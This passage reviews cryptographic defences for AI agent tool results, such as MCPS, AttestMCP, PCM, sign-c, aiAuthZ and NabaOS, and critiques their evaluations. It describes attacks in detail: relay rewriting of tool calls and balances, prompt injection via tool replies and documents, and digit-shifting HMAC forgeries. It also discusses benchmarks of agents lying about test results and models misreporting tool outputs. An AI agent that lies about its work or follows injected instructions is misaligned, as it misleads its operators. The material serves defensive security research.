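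Maloyan and Namiot built AttestMCP as a client-side program for their experiments. Such a program can check an HMAC, but it can't make a remote bank produce one. To protect the whole path, the bank would also have to install signing code.

### Microsoft's toolkit: a specification and different code

*MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of programs for controlling what agents do. It describes a gateway between agents and tool servers, including a component that signs messages with an HMAC. The Microsoft code discussed earlier is a preview version for Rust, and it differs from the specification in important ways.

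| | Specification | Rust code |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the HMAC | Payload, nonce, time, optional sender | Time, nonce, payload |
| Time format | Date and time as text | Seconds since 1970 |
| HMAC format | Hexadecimal | Base64 |
| Shortest permitted key | 32 bytes | 1 byte |
| Looks up the nonce | Before checking the HMAC | After checking the HMAC |
| Largest cache | 10,000 nonces | No limit |

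The specification requires every version of the toolkit to conform to it, but the Rust code computes a different HMAC, so a service that followed the specification would reject every message from the Rust code. The specification also puts the HMAC check between looking up the nonce and storing it, which allows the race between two workers that the Rust code's lock prevents.

#### A balance that grows by one digit

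The specification's formula joins the fields without anything between them:

HMAC(key, payload + nonce + time + sender)

The accompanying text mentions a separator, but the formula has none. Suppose a developer signs only the output of a tool that returns a bare number, `1200`, with a nonce that begins with `9b2e`. The HMAC then covers text that begins with `12009b2e`. An attacker can move the `9` from the nonce to the payload, sending `12009` with a nonce that begins with `b2e`. The joined text is the same, so the HMAC is still valid for a balance of 12,009 euros. The shortened nonce is also new to the cache.

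As with the colon problem in the Rust code, complete JSON messages are safe from this attack, and a strict check of the nonce's length and format would stop it.

#### Settings that let replays through

The Rust code lets a developer separately set how far a timestamp may differ from the verifier's clock and how long the store keeps each nonce, and it accepts any values above zero. If the developer allows a difference of 300 seconds but keeps nonces for only 60, the store would delete the balance's nonce after one minute and the verifier would accept a replay for another four.

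Microsoft's own tests use a 60-second window and keep nonces for 120 seconds. This follows the rule of keeping nonces for twice the window, but it leaves a one-second gap. If a message is dated 60 seconds ahead, the code still accepts it during the 120th second after it arrives, but deletes its nonce at the start of that second. Keeping nonces for 121 seconds would close the gap.

The specification sets a window of five minutes and a limit of 10,000 nonces, enough for about 33 messages a second. When the cache exceeds the limit, the program should delete expired nonces. If none have expired, the specification doesn't define whether the program should refuse new messages or let the cache grow.

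#### What the HMAC leaves out

Neither version has a field for the receiver or the request. The 10:00 balance could therefore pass as the answer to the 10:04 question, or go to another agent that shares the key, unless the payload identifies both the call and the agent.

The Rust code has no sender field either. If the agent and the bank use the same key in both directions, an attacker can send the agent's own message back to it as if it came from the bank. The HMAC is valid, and the nonce isn't in the agent's store because the code stores nonces only when it checks a message. A runtime that expects a result should detect that it has received a request, but separate keys for the two directions are a more dependable defence.

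A developer must also connect the signing component to the gateway. Microsoft lists the checks the gateway runs on each tool call, such as permissions and rate limits, and on each response, such as scans for passwords and injected instructions. Neither list includes a signature check. The gateway can also remove dangerous text from a response, so it would have to check the tool's HMAC before removing anything.

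### HTTP signatures

A developer whose tools communicate over the web can use a published standard instead of designing a new envelope. RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), lets a program sign chosen parts of a web request or response. Sharif cites it as the model for adding signatures alongside a message without changing its format.

The signature covers header fields and other details such as the web address, but not the body directly. A second standard, RFC 9530, defines a `Content-Digest` header that contains a hash of the body. To cover the body, the sender adds this header and includes it in the signature.

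Together, the two standards can express almost all of the minimal envelope. A response signature can cover the `Content-Digest` of the response and, with a special mark, the `Content-Digest` of the request that led to it. Its parameters can include a key identifier, a creation time, an expiry time and a nonce. To identify the receiver, the bank would have to add and sign a custom header.

RFC 9421 lets each application decide which parts of a message the sender must sign and whether the receiver must store nonces, so a tool that "uses HTTP signatures" may not detect replay. The hash covers the exact bytes of the body, so it will no longer match if a gateway reformats the JSON. A tool that runs on the same machine as the agent may not use HTTP, in which case there are no headers to sign.

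Two projects use these signatures to identify agents to websites. Web Bot Auth helps a site recognise automated visitors, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant recognise an agent that is shopping for a customer. In both, the agent signs its request. This protects the merchant from impostors but doesn't protect the agent from a relay that alters the price in the merchant's reply.

### aiAuthZ: signing what the user said

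Kodathala's aiAuthZ also protects only one direction, but it starts one step earlier, with the user's message to the agent. When the company's accountant writes "pay invoice 5", her program computes an HMAC over her user identifier, the session, a hash of the message, a nonce and the time. A gateway on a separate machine checks these values and records the message as the session's active message. The agent must include the active message's identifier with every tool call, and the gateway then checks whether the accountant may make that call.

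An attacker who replays the signed message fails because the gateway has stored its nonce. But the nonce doesn't limit tool calls. While "pay invoice 5" remains the active message, the agent can quote it for as many calls as the gateway's rate limits allow. Chio's kernel, described earlier, is stricter because it issues a separate nonce for each call.

The bank's answer is unsigned in this design. If a relay changes 1200 to 9200 and the agent decides to pay, the gateway approves the payment because the accountant is allowed to make it. Kodathala set out to stop other people from using the accountant's authority, so this attack is outside the design's scope. A company worried about false tool results would also need signed results.

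Kodathala has released the code. Normally, the gateway only returns a decision, and the agent's runtime then makes the call. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself and supplies passwords that the agent never sees. A gateway that forwards calls could also verify a signed result before passing it on.

### The designs side by side

The table also includes two designs from earlier sections. Ghosh's PCM is for messages between agents, and Luo and colleagues' sign-c is for messages between an agent and a model.

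| Design | What the sender hashes | What the signature or HMAC covers | Who chooses the nonce | Window | Cache | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPS | The whole message | Hash, nonce, time, passport ID | Signer | 300 s plus 60 s | All signers together | Requests and results |
| AttestMCP | Not specified | Content and server identity; other fields not specified | Not specified | 30 s | 1,000 nonces per server | All messages, by design |
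| Microsoft specification | Nothing separately | Payload, nonce, time, optional sender | Signer | 300 s | 10,000 nonces, or an external store | Any payload |
| Microsoft Rust code | Nothing separately | Time, nonce, payload | Signer | Set by the developer | No limit, or an external store | Any payload |
| aiAuthZ | The user's message | Hash, user, session, nonce, time | Signer | 300 s | Shared by all gateway processes | User messages only |
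| PCM | The whole message | The whole message | Signer | 300 s | 4,096 nonces per sender | Messages between agents |
| sign-c | The request and the executed part of the response | Both hashes, session, turn | No nonce | None | Only the current turn | Model requests and responses |

The signer chooses the nonce in every design whose nonce source is known, so the verifier needs a cache of nonces it has already seen. Only sign-c signs a hash of the request together with the response, and it was not built for messages between a tool and the agent. Anyone who adopts one of the MCP designs for tool results should add a request hash and the intended receiver to the signed data.

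### Receipts

A receipt is a signed record that a tool call took place. It may contain the same hashes as an envelope, but people use it later and for a different purpose. Some receipts permit one action and then become invalid. Others are evidence that an auditor may check any number of times.

#### A receipt that pays for one action

*Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026) is an anonymous proposal on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where people publish inventions. In the proposed design, the tool signs a receipt containing a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the caller's identifier, the time and a nonce. The agent attaches this receipt to its next request, which it sends to a program called a gate.

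In the bank example, the gate protects the payment system. The agent asks it to pay invoice 5 and attaches the bank's receipt for the balance query. The gate checks that the signature is valid, that the receipt is for the right account and that it is recent. It then marks the nonce as used. If the agent attaches the same receipt to a payment for invoice 6, the gate refuses the payment, and the agent has to query the balance again. An operator can also require several receipts, for example one from the bank and one from the system that records approvals.

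Of the receipt designs here, only this one enforces single use, and it does so at the best moment, just before payment. A nonce cache in the agent's runtime would not stop the agent from using one genuine balance to justify two payments.

The listed checks can miss an altered result, though. Suppose a relay changes 1200 to 9200 on the way to the agent but leaves the receipt unchanged. The agent accepts the false balance and requests a payment of 5000 euros. The receipt is genuine, recent and unused, so it passes. It proves that someone asked for the balance of account 17, but it contains only a hash of the answer. To catch the change, the agent must also send the result, and the gate must hash it, compare that hash with the one in the receipt and check that the balance covers the payment.

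Like the replicas described earlier, two gates would have to share a record of used nonces unless each accepts receipts only for its own account.

#### Receipts that record a decision

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format called Acta for recording whether a program allowed or denied a tool call. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, like MCPS. Typically, a proxy between the agent and the tool writes and signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the decision and the time.

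A hash of the tool's input or output is optional in an Acta receipt, so a receipt can be valid and complete without any evidence of what the bank answered. To verify a receipt, a program finds the issuer's public key and checks the signature. This doesn't use up the receipt, so an auditor can verify it again later.

Another optional field helps two monitoring systems recognise that they have recorded the same action. It is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the required permissions and the time. It can't replace a request hash because it doesn't include the arguments. Queries for accounts 17 and 18 at the same moment could have the same value.

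Farley wants receipts to reveal little and leaves out the contents of requests. But the optional hash may come with a preview of up to 256 characters, which would contain the bank's entire 50-character result. An operator who wants to keep balances private should turn the preview off.

The draft also gives two conflicting rules for signing. In one section the issuer signs the canonical text, and in a later one it signs the SHA-256 hash of that text. With Ed25519 the two rules produce different signatures, so programs that followed different sections would reject each other's receipts.

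#### Receipts against a model's own mistakes

NabaOS, the system in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses receipts to catch a model that misreports what its tools returned. The agent's runtime runs the tool, signs a receipt with an HMAC and stores it. The model sees the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the HMAC key. When the model makes a claim about the output, it is supposed to name the receipt that supports it. A checking program then looks up the receipt. If the model wrote "you have 5 emails from Alice" and the receipt records 3, the program flags the claim.

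The receipt can't show changes made before the runtime signed the receipt. If a relay has already changed the balance to 9200 euros, the runtime signs that amount, and the model's report of 9200 euros matches the receipt.

The paper states that the receipt's signature protects the count of results, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the list of extracted facts, such as the sender's name. The program compares the model's claims with these values. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without affecting the HMAC. The program could guard against this by checking the original output against its signed hash and then extracting the values again.

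Limiting each receipt to one use would not work here, because several sentences in one answer may rely on the same receipt. The runtime keeps a complete list of the session's receipts, so the checking program can detect a tool call that the model never mentions.

| Receipt | Who signs it | Evidence of the result | Can someone use it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call receipt for a gate | The tool | Hash of the response | No, the gate records the nonce |
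| Acta | The program that allowed or denied the call | Optional hash | Yes, as a record |
| NabaOS | The agent's runtime | Hash of the output | Yes, for several claims |
| aiAuthZ receipt | The gateway | None, only a hash of the user's message | Yes, as a record |

The aiAuthZ receipt is a QR code that Kodathala's gateway issues for each accepted message. It contains an HMAC over the user, the message identifier and the message hash. The gateway can still check the receipt from a forwarded screenshot. The receipt shows that the accountant wrote "pay invoice 5", but not what the bank's tool returned.

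### Signatures on a model's reasoning

Anthropic and Google use signatures in products that many agents depend on, but for model output rather than tool results. Their models can produce reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The provider returns this reasoning, or an encrypted form of it, with a signature. The agent's runtime sends both back with the next request so the model can continue where it stopped.

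Anthropic uses a signature to confirm that its model wrote the returned reasoning. Google's "thought signatures" mainly preserve the model's reasoning from one turn to the next. Neither company describes its signatures as protection against replay. Accepting each signature only once would also break ordinary conversations, because the runtime may have to resend reasoning on later turns, as it does with tool results.

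The tool result in the same request has no such signature, because the runtime supplies it and the provider has no earlier copy to compare it with. A relay on this path could therefore change the bank balance in the tool result while leaving the signed reasoning intact.

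## What have tests of these defences measured?

PCM, sign-c, AttestMCP, aiAuthZ and NabaOS are the five designs with published experiments. Only the PCM experiment replays old messages to a receiver, and only the sign-c experiment has a relay change messages in transit. None of the experiments has a relay alter or repeat a signed tool result between a tool and an agent, so their results apply only indirectly to the bank balance.

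### PCM-Lies: 712 false messages and ten receivers

Ghosh published PCM-Lies, a benchmark of false claims between agents, together with PCM in October 2026. It contains 926 messages from runs in which programs actually did the work. In these runs, twelve software test suites passed, twelve failed, and five passed and then failed after a code change. Other runs fetched pages from a local web server, wrote files or asked for approvals. The benchmark labels each message by what happened in the run, such as a test suite's latest result, so no verifier's verdict affected the labels. It labels 712 of the messages as lies.

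The benchmark's lies fall into 16 classes. For example, the sender may claim that a failed test passed, cite records from another agent's run, widen a permission or replay an old message. The sender is always the one lying, and usually writes the false claim before the signer signs the message. The benchmark therefore doesn't test cases where a relay changes an honest sender's message.

Ten receivers checked every message. Two were PCM verifiers, one accepted everything, and one checked only the PCM signer's signature. The other six were models of existing protocols. Ghosh wrote these models from the protocols' specifications, without running their software, and added them after seeing PCM's results.

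| Receiver | What it checks | Replays caught, of 50 | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 0 | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | The sender's description of itself | 0 | 712 |
| uAgents, from the company Fetch.ai | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 10 | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature, the address, a 300-second window and a nonce cache | 30 | 682 |
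| Signature only | The PCM signer's signature | 0 | 643 |
| SCITT, a standard for public logs | Whether a trusted log contains the cited records | 0 | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | A signed permission to buy something | 14 | 509 |
| AP2, a payment protocol | A signed permission to buy something | 14 | 504 |
| PCM, both verifiers | Signature, evidence, permissions and replay | 50 | 10 |

#### What the 50 replays tested

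The RFC 9421 model caught the 30 replays that repeated a stored nonce, went to the wrong receiver or arrived outside the window. It missed ten that came after the receiver restarted and ten that were older than PCM's floor, the earliest timestamp PCM will accept from a sender. The uAgents model has no nonce cache and caught only the ten replays sent to the wrong receiver.

The result of 30 out of 50 means the model handled three kinds of replay and failed on two, so it isn't an estimate of how many replays such a receiver would stop in practice. A server that never restarts would do better, and an attacker who can make the server restart might succeed every time.

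Both failures also depend on how Ghosh modelled the cache, so the 20 misses are evidence against small caches held only in memory rather than against RFC 9421. The model loses its nonces in a restart, which the standard doesn't require. A server that saved them to disk would have caught those ten replays. A floor is needed only if the cache deletes nonces before their messages expire, so a cache with room for all 300 seconds of nonces would have caught the other ten.

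Two of the kinds of replay tested, those outside the window and those below the floor, were not in the original test plan. Only PCM has a floor among the receivers compared, so adding replays below the floor favours PCM. The replay tests also leave out the two gaps in PCM described earlier, a restart after a message dated in the future and a clock that moves backwards, so PCM's perfect score on replays doesn't show that it would withstand either.

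#### Why the nonce cache accepted 682 lies

The RFC 9421 model caught 30 of the 50 replays and no other lies. It accepted 682 lies, including the 20 replays it missed. It accepted the other 662 because the sender had signed them with its own key and the standard has no rule for judging a claim such as "the tests passed". These 662 lies don't occur if the bank is honest and only the relay attacks, so for signed tool results the number of replays caught is more relevant than the number of lies accepted.

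A receiver that combined the checks of AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 still accepted 365 lies, or 51.3%. It also accepted 18 of the 20 replays that the RFC 9421 model had missed, so the additional signatures did little to make up for the lack of a lasting record of used nonces.

#### What PCM's own score means

PCM accepted ten lies, which Ghosh reports as a rate of 1.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.6%). In five, the sender cited a test pass that a later failure had overturned, and in the other five it cited a file that it had since overwritten.

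That interval is of little use because the lies were not a random sample of those that agents tell. The benchmark's author chose how many of each kind to include. PCM accepted all ten lies that rested on genuine but outdated evidence, and it would probably have accepted a hundred if the benchmark had included that many.

The score also comes from a rerun of the benchmark. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then repaired three flaws and added 47 messages to test the repairs. This is sensible engineering, but the final score would be more convincing if it came from lies that hadn't guided the repairs.

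The paper reports that two of its four predictions were wrong. PCM accepted at least one lie, when the prediction was none, and it proved 76 of the 78 honest claims backed by independent records (97.4%), when the prediction was at least 99%. Of the 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. In both rejected messages, the agent had truthfully reported reaching a website, but the site had returned "page not found" and PCM counted that as a failure to reach it.

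### sign-c: a relay that rewrites responses

Luo and colleagues ran new-api, a widely used open-source relay, on their own equipment and used it as the attacker, changing tool calls in the responses of five models. The attacks usually worked without sign-c.

| Tasks | What counted as a successful attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug repairs in Django, a web framework, from the benchmark SWE-bench | The repair failed a hidden security check | 69.0% |
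| Programming problems from the benchmark APPS | The same, among solutions that passed the public tests | 99.7% |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB), with agents in ten professional roles | The agent took the attacker's action | 89.1% |
| AgentDojo, with office, banking and travel tasks | The agent made the attacker's tool call | 72.5% |

The Django test used 12 bugs and five models, making 60 attempts. The reported success rate of 69.0% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 60, but it does match 40 out of 58. The paper later reuses 58 altered repairs, so the rate may exclude two attempts. Without an attack, 10.5% of repairs failed the same security check. The public tests would have given a developer little warning, because altered repairs passed them in 51.7% of cases, compared with 58.1% or 61.0% for unaltered ones (the paper gives both figures).

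The 99.7% success rate on APPS excludes solutions that failed the public tests. Across all APPS tasks, the attack succeeded in 72.6%. On ASB, its success rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. Prompt injection reached 42.6% on the same benchmark, but Luo and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instruction, while a relay doesn't need the model to comply.

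#### With the signature check switched on

The researchers then ran 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django repairs through sign-c, which rejected all 411. The best of the programs that look for suspicious content caught 30% of the APPS alterations and 9% of the Django ones, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Those programs have to assess whether the code looks harmful, while sign-c only checks whether the signed part has changed. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c reduced the attack's success rate from 74.6% to zero.

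A perfect score is expected because the relay has no signing key. An altered tool call could have passed only through a programming error or a broken cryptographic function, so the experiment mainly checks that the program compares the right fields.

Another test, with 439 pairs of original and altered APPS responses, is more informative because it varied which parts the gateway signed. When the signature left out the tool calls, sign-c detected none of the alterations. When it included the prose, sign-c rejected every honest response that a relay had reformatted. A signature over the exact bytes failed when the relay moved just one field. These results support signing a canonical form that leaves out the prose, at least for agents that execute only the tool calls.

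sign-c rejected none of 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses. If these count as independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of false rejections is 0.43%. An agent that needs 20 model responses for a task could still lose about 8% of its tasks at that rate. The reformatting tests also covered only changes in field order and spacing, on one relay. A relay that translates responses between two providers' formats makes larger changes.

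The agent completed 80.9% of its AgentDojo tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% when it had neither a defence nor an attacker. The rate may be lower because the shim can reject a false response but can't recover the original. A relay that alters every response would still stop the agent's work.

#### No test of replay

When Luo and colleagues write that they "replay" altered responses, they mean that they run saved test cases again. They don't report delivering an old response with its valid signature. There is a good argument that the signed session and turn numbers should expose such a response, but the experiments don't test this.

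The attack figures also don't apply directly to tool results. An agent executes a changed tool call as it stands, but a changed tool result, such as a false bank balance, first has to influence the model's next decision, so it might cause harm less often than a changed call.

### AttestMCP: which part did the work?

Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from the benchmark InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, and wrote 137 themselves. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, models released in 2024. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of scenarios with ordinary MCP and in 12.4% with AttestMCP.

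This is a large reduction, but AttestMCP adds several protections. Besides HMACs and nonces, it uses certificates for each server's permissions, restricts the movement of data between servers, and labels prompts that come from a server. MCP lets a server prompt the agent's model, a feature called sampling, and without a label the model may mistake the server's prompt for the user's.

| Attack | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP | Can an HMAC stop it? |
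|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | 47.8% | 18.4% | No, an honest server authenticates the document as it found it |
| Instructions in a tool's reply | 52.1% | 14.2% | Only if someone other than the server inserted them |
| One server influences calls to another | 61.3% | 8.7% | No, the compromised server authenticates its own output |
| A server writes a prompt in the user's name | 67.2% | 11.3% | Not by itself, although it can protect the label |

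None of these attacks is a replay, so the nonces probably contributed nothing to the reduction. The HMACs can't have contributed much either, at least against the attackers that Maloyan and Namiot describe, who either control a server and its HMAC key or plant text in documents that a server reads.

The second row could still overstate the value of HMACs. The test program inserted instructions into tool replies, but it is unclear from the paper's description whether it did so before or after the server computed the HMAC. If it did so after, the check would have rejected the replies. A real compromised server would insert the instructions before computing the HMAC, so its replies would pass the check.

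An ablation, which repeats an experiment with one part switched off at a time, would settle the question. The paper reports none for the HMACs or nonces, but it separately measures what happens when the agent keeps data from different servers apart.

| Rule for data passing between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user each time | 31.7% | 87.4% |
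| Block all of it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking alone reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks to 8.7%, the same as the complete AttestMCP, so it can account for the whole improvement against these attacks. It also reduced the share of completed tasks by about a third. However, AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, and that rule allowed 31.7% of attacks, so the main experiment may have used the stricter blocking rule instead.

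The headline figures are also slightly inconsistent. Any weighting of the four kinds of attack that gives 52.8% for MCP gives at least 13.8% for AttestMCP, so the reported 12.4% is too low if both averages cover the same scenarios. The discrepancy is small compared with the total reduction, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to resolve it.

Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read every authorisation request carefully, but warn that real users may click "Allow" out of habit. They also didn't test attackers who know about AttestMCP and try to evade it. The experiment provides some evidence that isolating servers helps, but almost none that message authentication or nonce caches do.

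### aiAuthZ: a small test of identity

Kodathala's main experiment tested 15 models against eight attacks. Among the models that completed all eight, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%. With the aiAuthZ gateway in place, no attack succeeded. But every caller in this experiment had a non-owner's permissions, and the gateway's policy doesn't let non-owners use the dangerous tools. The policy therefore blocked the attacks, and the result would be the same if the gateway had no HMACs or nonces.

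A smaller experiment does isolate the effect of checking the user's identity. It used nine cases from a published study in which people manipulated agents. The full gateway blocked all nine, while a version that checked each call's arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the agent's owner and made a request that the real owner could have made. A gateway that doesn't check who sent the message can only allow such a request for everyone or block it for everyone.

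This is the clearest evidence in the five papers that authentication itself can prevent an attack, but it covers only nine cases, and Kodathala wrote both the reduced and the full version. The authenticated message also comes from the user, so the experiment supports signing tool results only by analogy.

The gateway's 58 automated tests cover nonce verification, and all of them pass. They show that the code does what its author intended in the cases he tested. The paper doesn't report testing a replay attack on a running system, such as the setup it warns about, where two gateway processes fail to share their nonces.

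Another test covered the QR receipts that the gateway issues for users' messages. All 25 attempts to pass off a receipt made with the wrong key failed. The tag is 128 bits long, so a false tag would match by chance about once in 10³⁸ attempts, and 25 trials can only check that the program compares the tags.

The same test also shows how fragile a signature over exact bytes is. Kodathala signed image files with Ed25519, and all 25 signatures were valid on the untouched files, but none was valid after compression, resizing, a screenshot or cropping. The QR receipts, which encode the signed values as a pattern, passed 94% of the time on average, though two of the 25 failed even on the untouched image.

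### NabaOS: errors made by the model

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* tests NabaOS on 1,800 invented responses in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contain an error, such as a tool call that never happened, a wrong number of emails or a claim that a search found nothing. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the 600 correct responses.

All six kinds of error come from the model. Nobody in the test alters a tool's output, forges a receipt or reuses an old one. NabaOS finds the errors by comparing the response with its records of tool calls, so unsigned records would probably have given the same score, as long as the model couldn't edit them. The experiment supports keeping records of tool calls, but it doesn't measure what the HMAC adds.

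The detection rate is also uncertain. The six kinds of error occur equally often, and their reported detection rates average 87.2%. The rates for the four languages average 90.8%, which fits the headline rate. Both averages cover the same 1,200 responses and should agree, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

### What do the checks cost?

| Design | What the authors timed | Time | Size |
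|---|---|---|---|
| AttestMCP | Looking up and storing a nonce | 0.1 ms | Not reported |
| AttestMCP | All checks on a message | 8.3 ms, or 2.4 ms once the certificate is in memory | Not reported |
| sign-c | Signing, checking, encrypting and decrypting | 2.97 ms | 373-byte envelope |
| PCM | Checking a message | 0.80 or 1.22 ms, depending on the verifier | 1.9 to 11.7 KB for the whole message |
| aiAuthZ | Deciding whether to allow a tool call | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | Not reported |
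| NabaOS | Checking a response | 12 ms | Not reported |

These times are medians, except for the aiAuthZ range and the NabaOS figure. They come from different machines and cover different work, so they can't show which design is fastest. The aiAuthZ range, for example, excludes the signature and nonce checks, which the gateway runs earlier, when the user's message arrives.

In AttestMCP, remembering nonces takes about 1% of the 8.3 ms spent on a server's first message. Checking the certificate takes 4.2 ms and checking the HMAC takes 0.3 ms. These three steps account for 4.6 ms, and the rest presumably goes on work that the paper doesn't list.

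In sign-c, the gateway's signing step takes 1.96 ms, of which the Ed25519 signature takes only 0.057 ms. Preparing the data probably takes most of the rest. Luo and colleagues report an overhead of 2.97 ms, or 0.0167%. The percentage is so low because the model took a median of 17.8 seconds to respond. If a bank's tool answered in 50 ms, the same overhead would add about 6%. It would still be a very small part of the total delay if the agent then waited several seconds for its model.

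Message size depends mostly on what else the message has to prove. The sign-c envelope is 373 bytes, about seven times as large as the bank's 50-byte result, but still very little data to send over a network. A PCM message with one claim takes 4.2 to 6.1 KB, which is 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Most of that is log records and the evidence that they belong to the log, while replay protection needs only the nonce and the time.

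PCM's verification times don't include a delay before the message is sent. An honest sender can't cite a recent tool call until the signer publishes a log state that covers it. This takes about one second, roughly a thousand times as long as checking the message. An agent that only has to check that a bank balance is signed and fresh doesn't need this evidence, so it wouldn't have to wait.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

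The designers ran all five evaluations themselves, and none of the papers reports an independent replication. This matters most where the designers had to make choices that could favour their own work. Ghosh, for example, wrote the protocol, the lies and the models of the rival protocols, and Kodathala wrote both versions of the gateway in the identity test. It matters less for results like the RFC 9421 model's failure after a restart, which is predictable because its cache exists only in memory.

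Ghosh generated the first version of PCM-Lies three times and got the same counts, apart from one message whose label changed. The final version comes from a single run on one Mac. Some results would change on Linux because it reads certain unusual web addresses differently. The main attack rates in the sign-c paper also come from single runs.

Other researchers can repeat part of this work. The code for PCM-Lies, sign-c and aiAuthZ is public, and Kodathala also saved the models' responses, because providers may change or withdraw the models. The NabaOS paper announces a code release but omits the address to keep the review anonymous. Maloyan and Namiot give no link to the AttestMCP code, so running the missing ablation would require rebuilding the system from its description.
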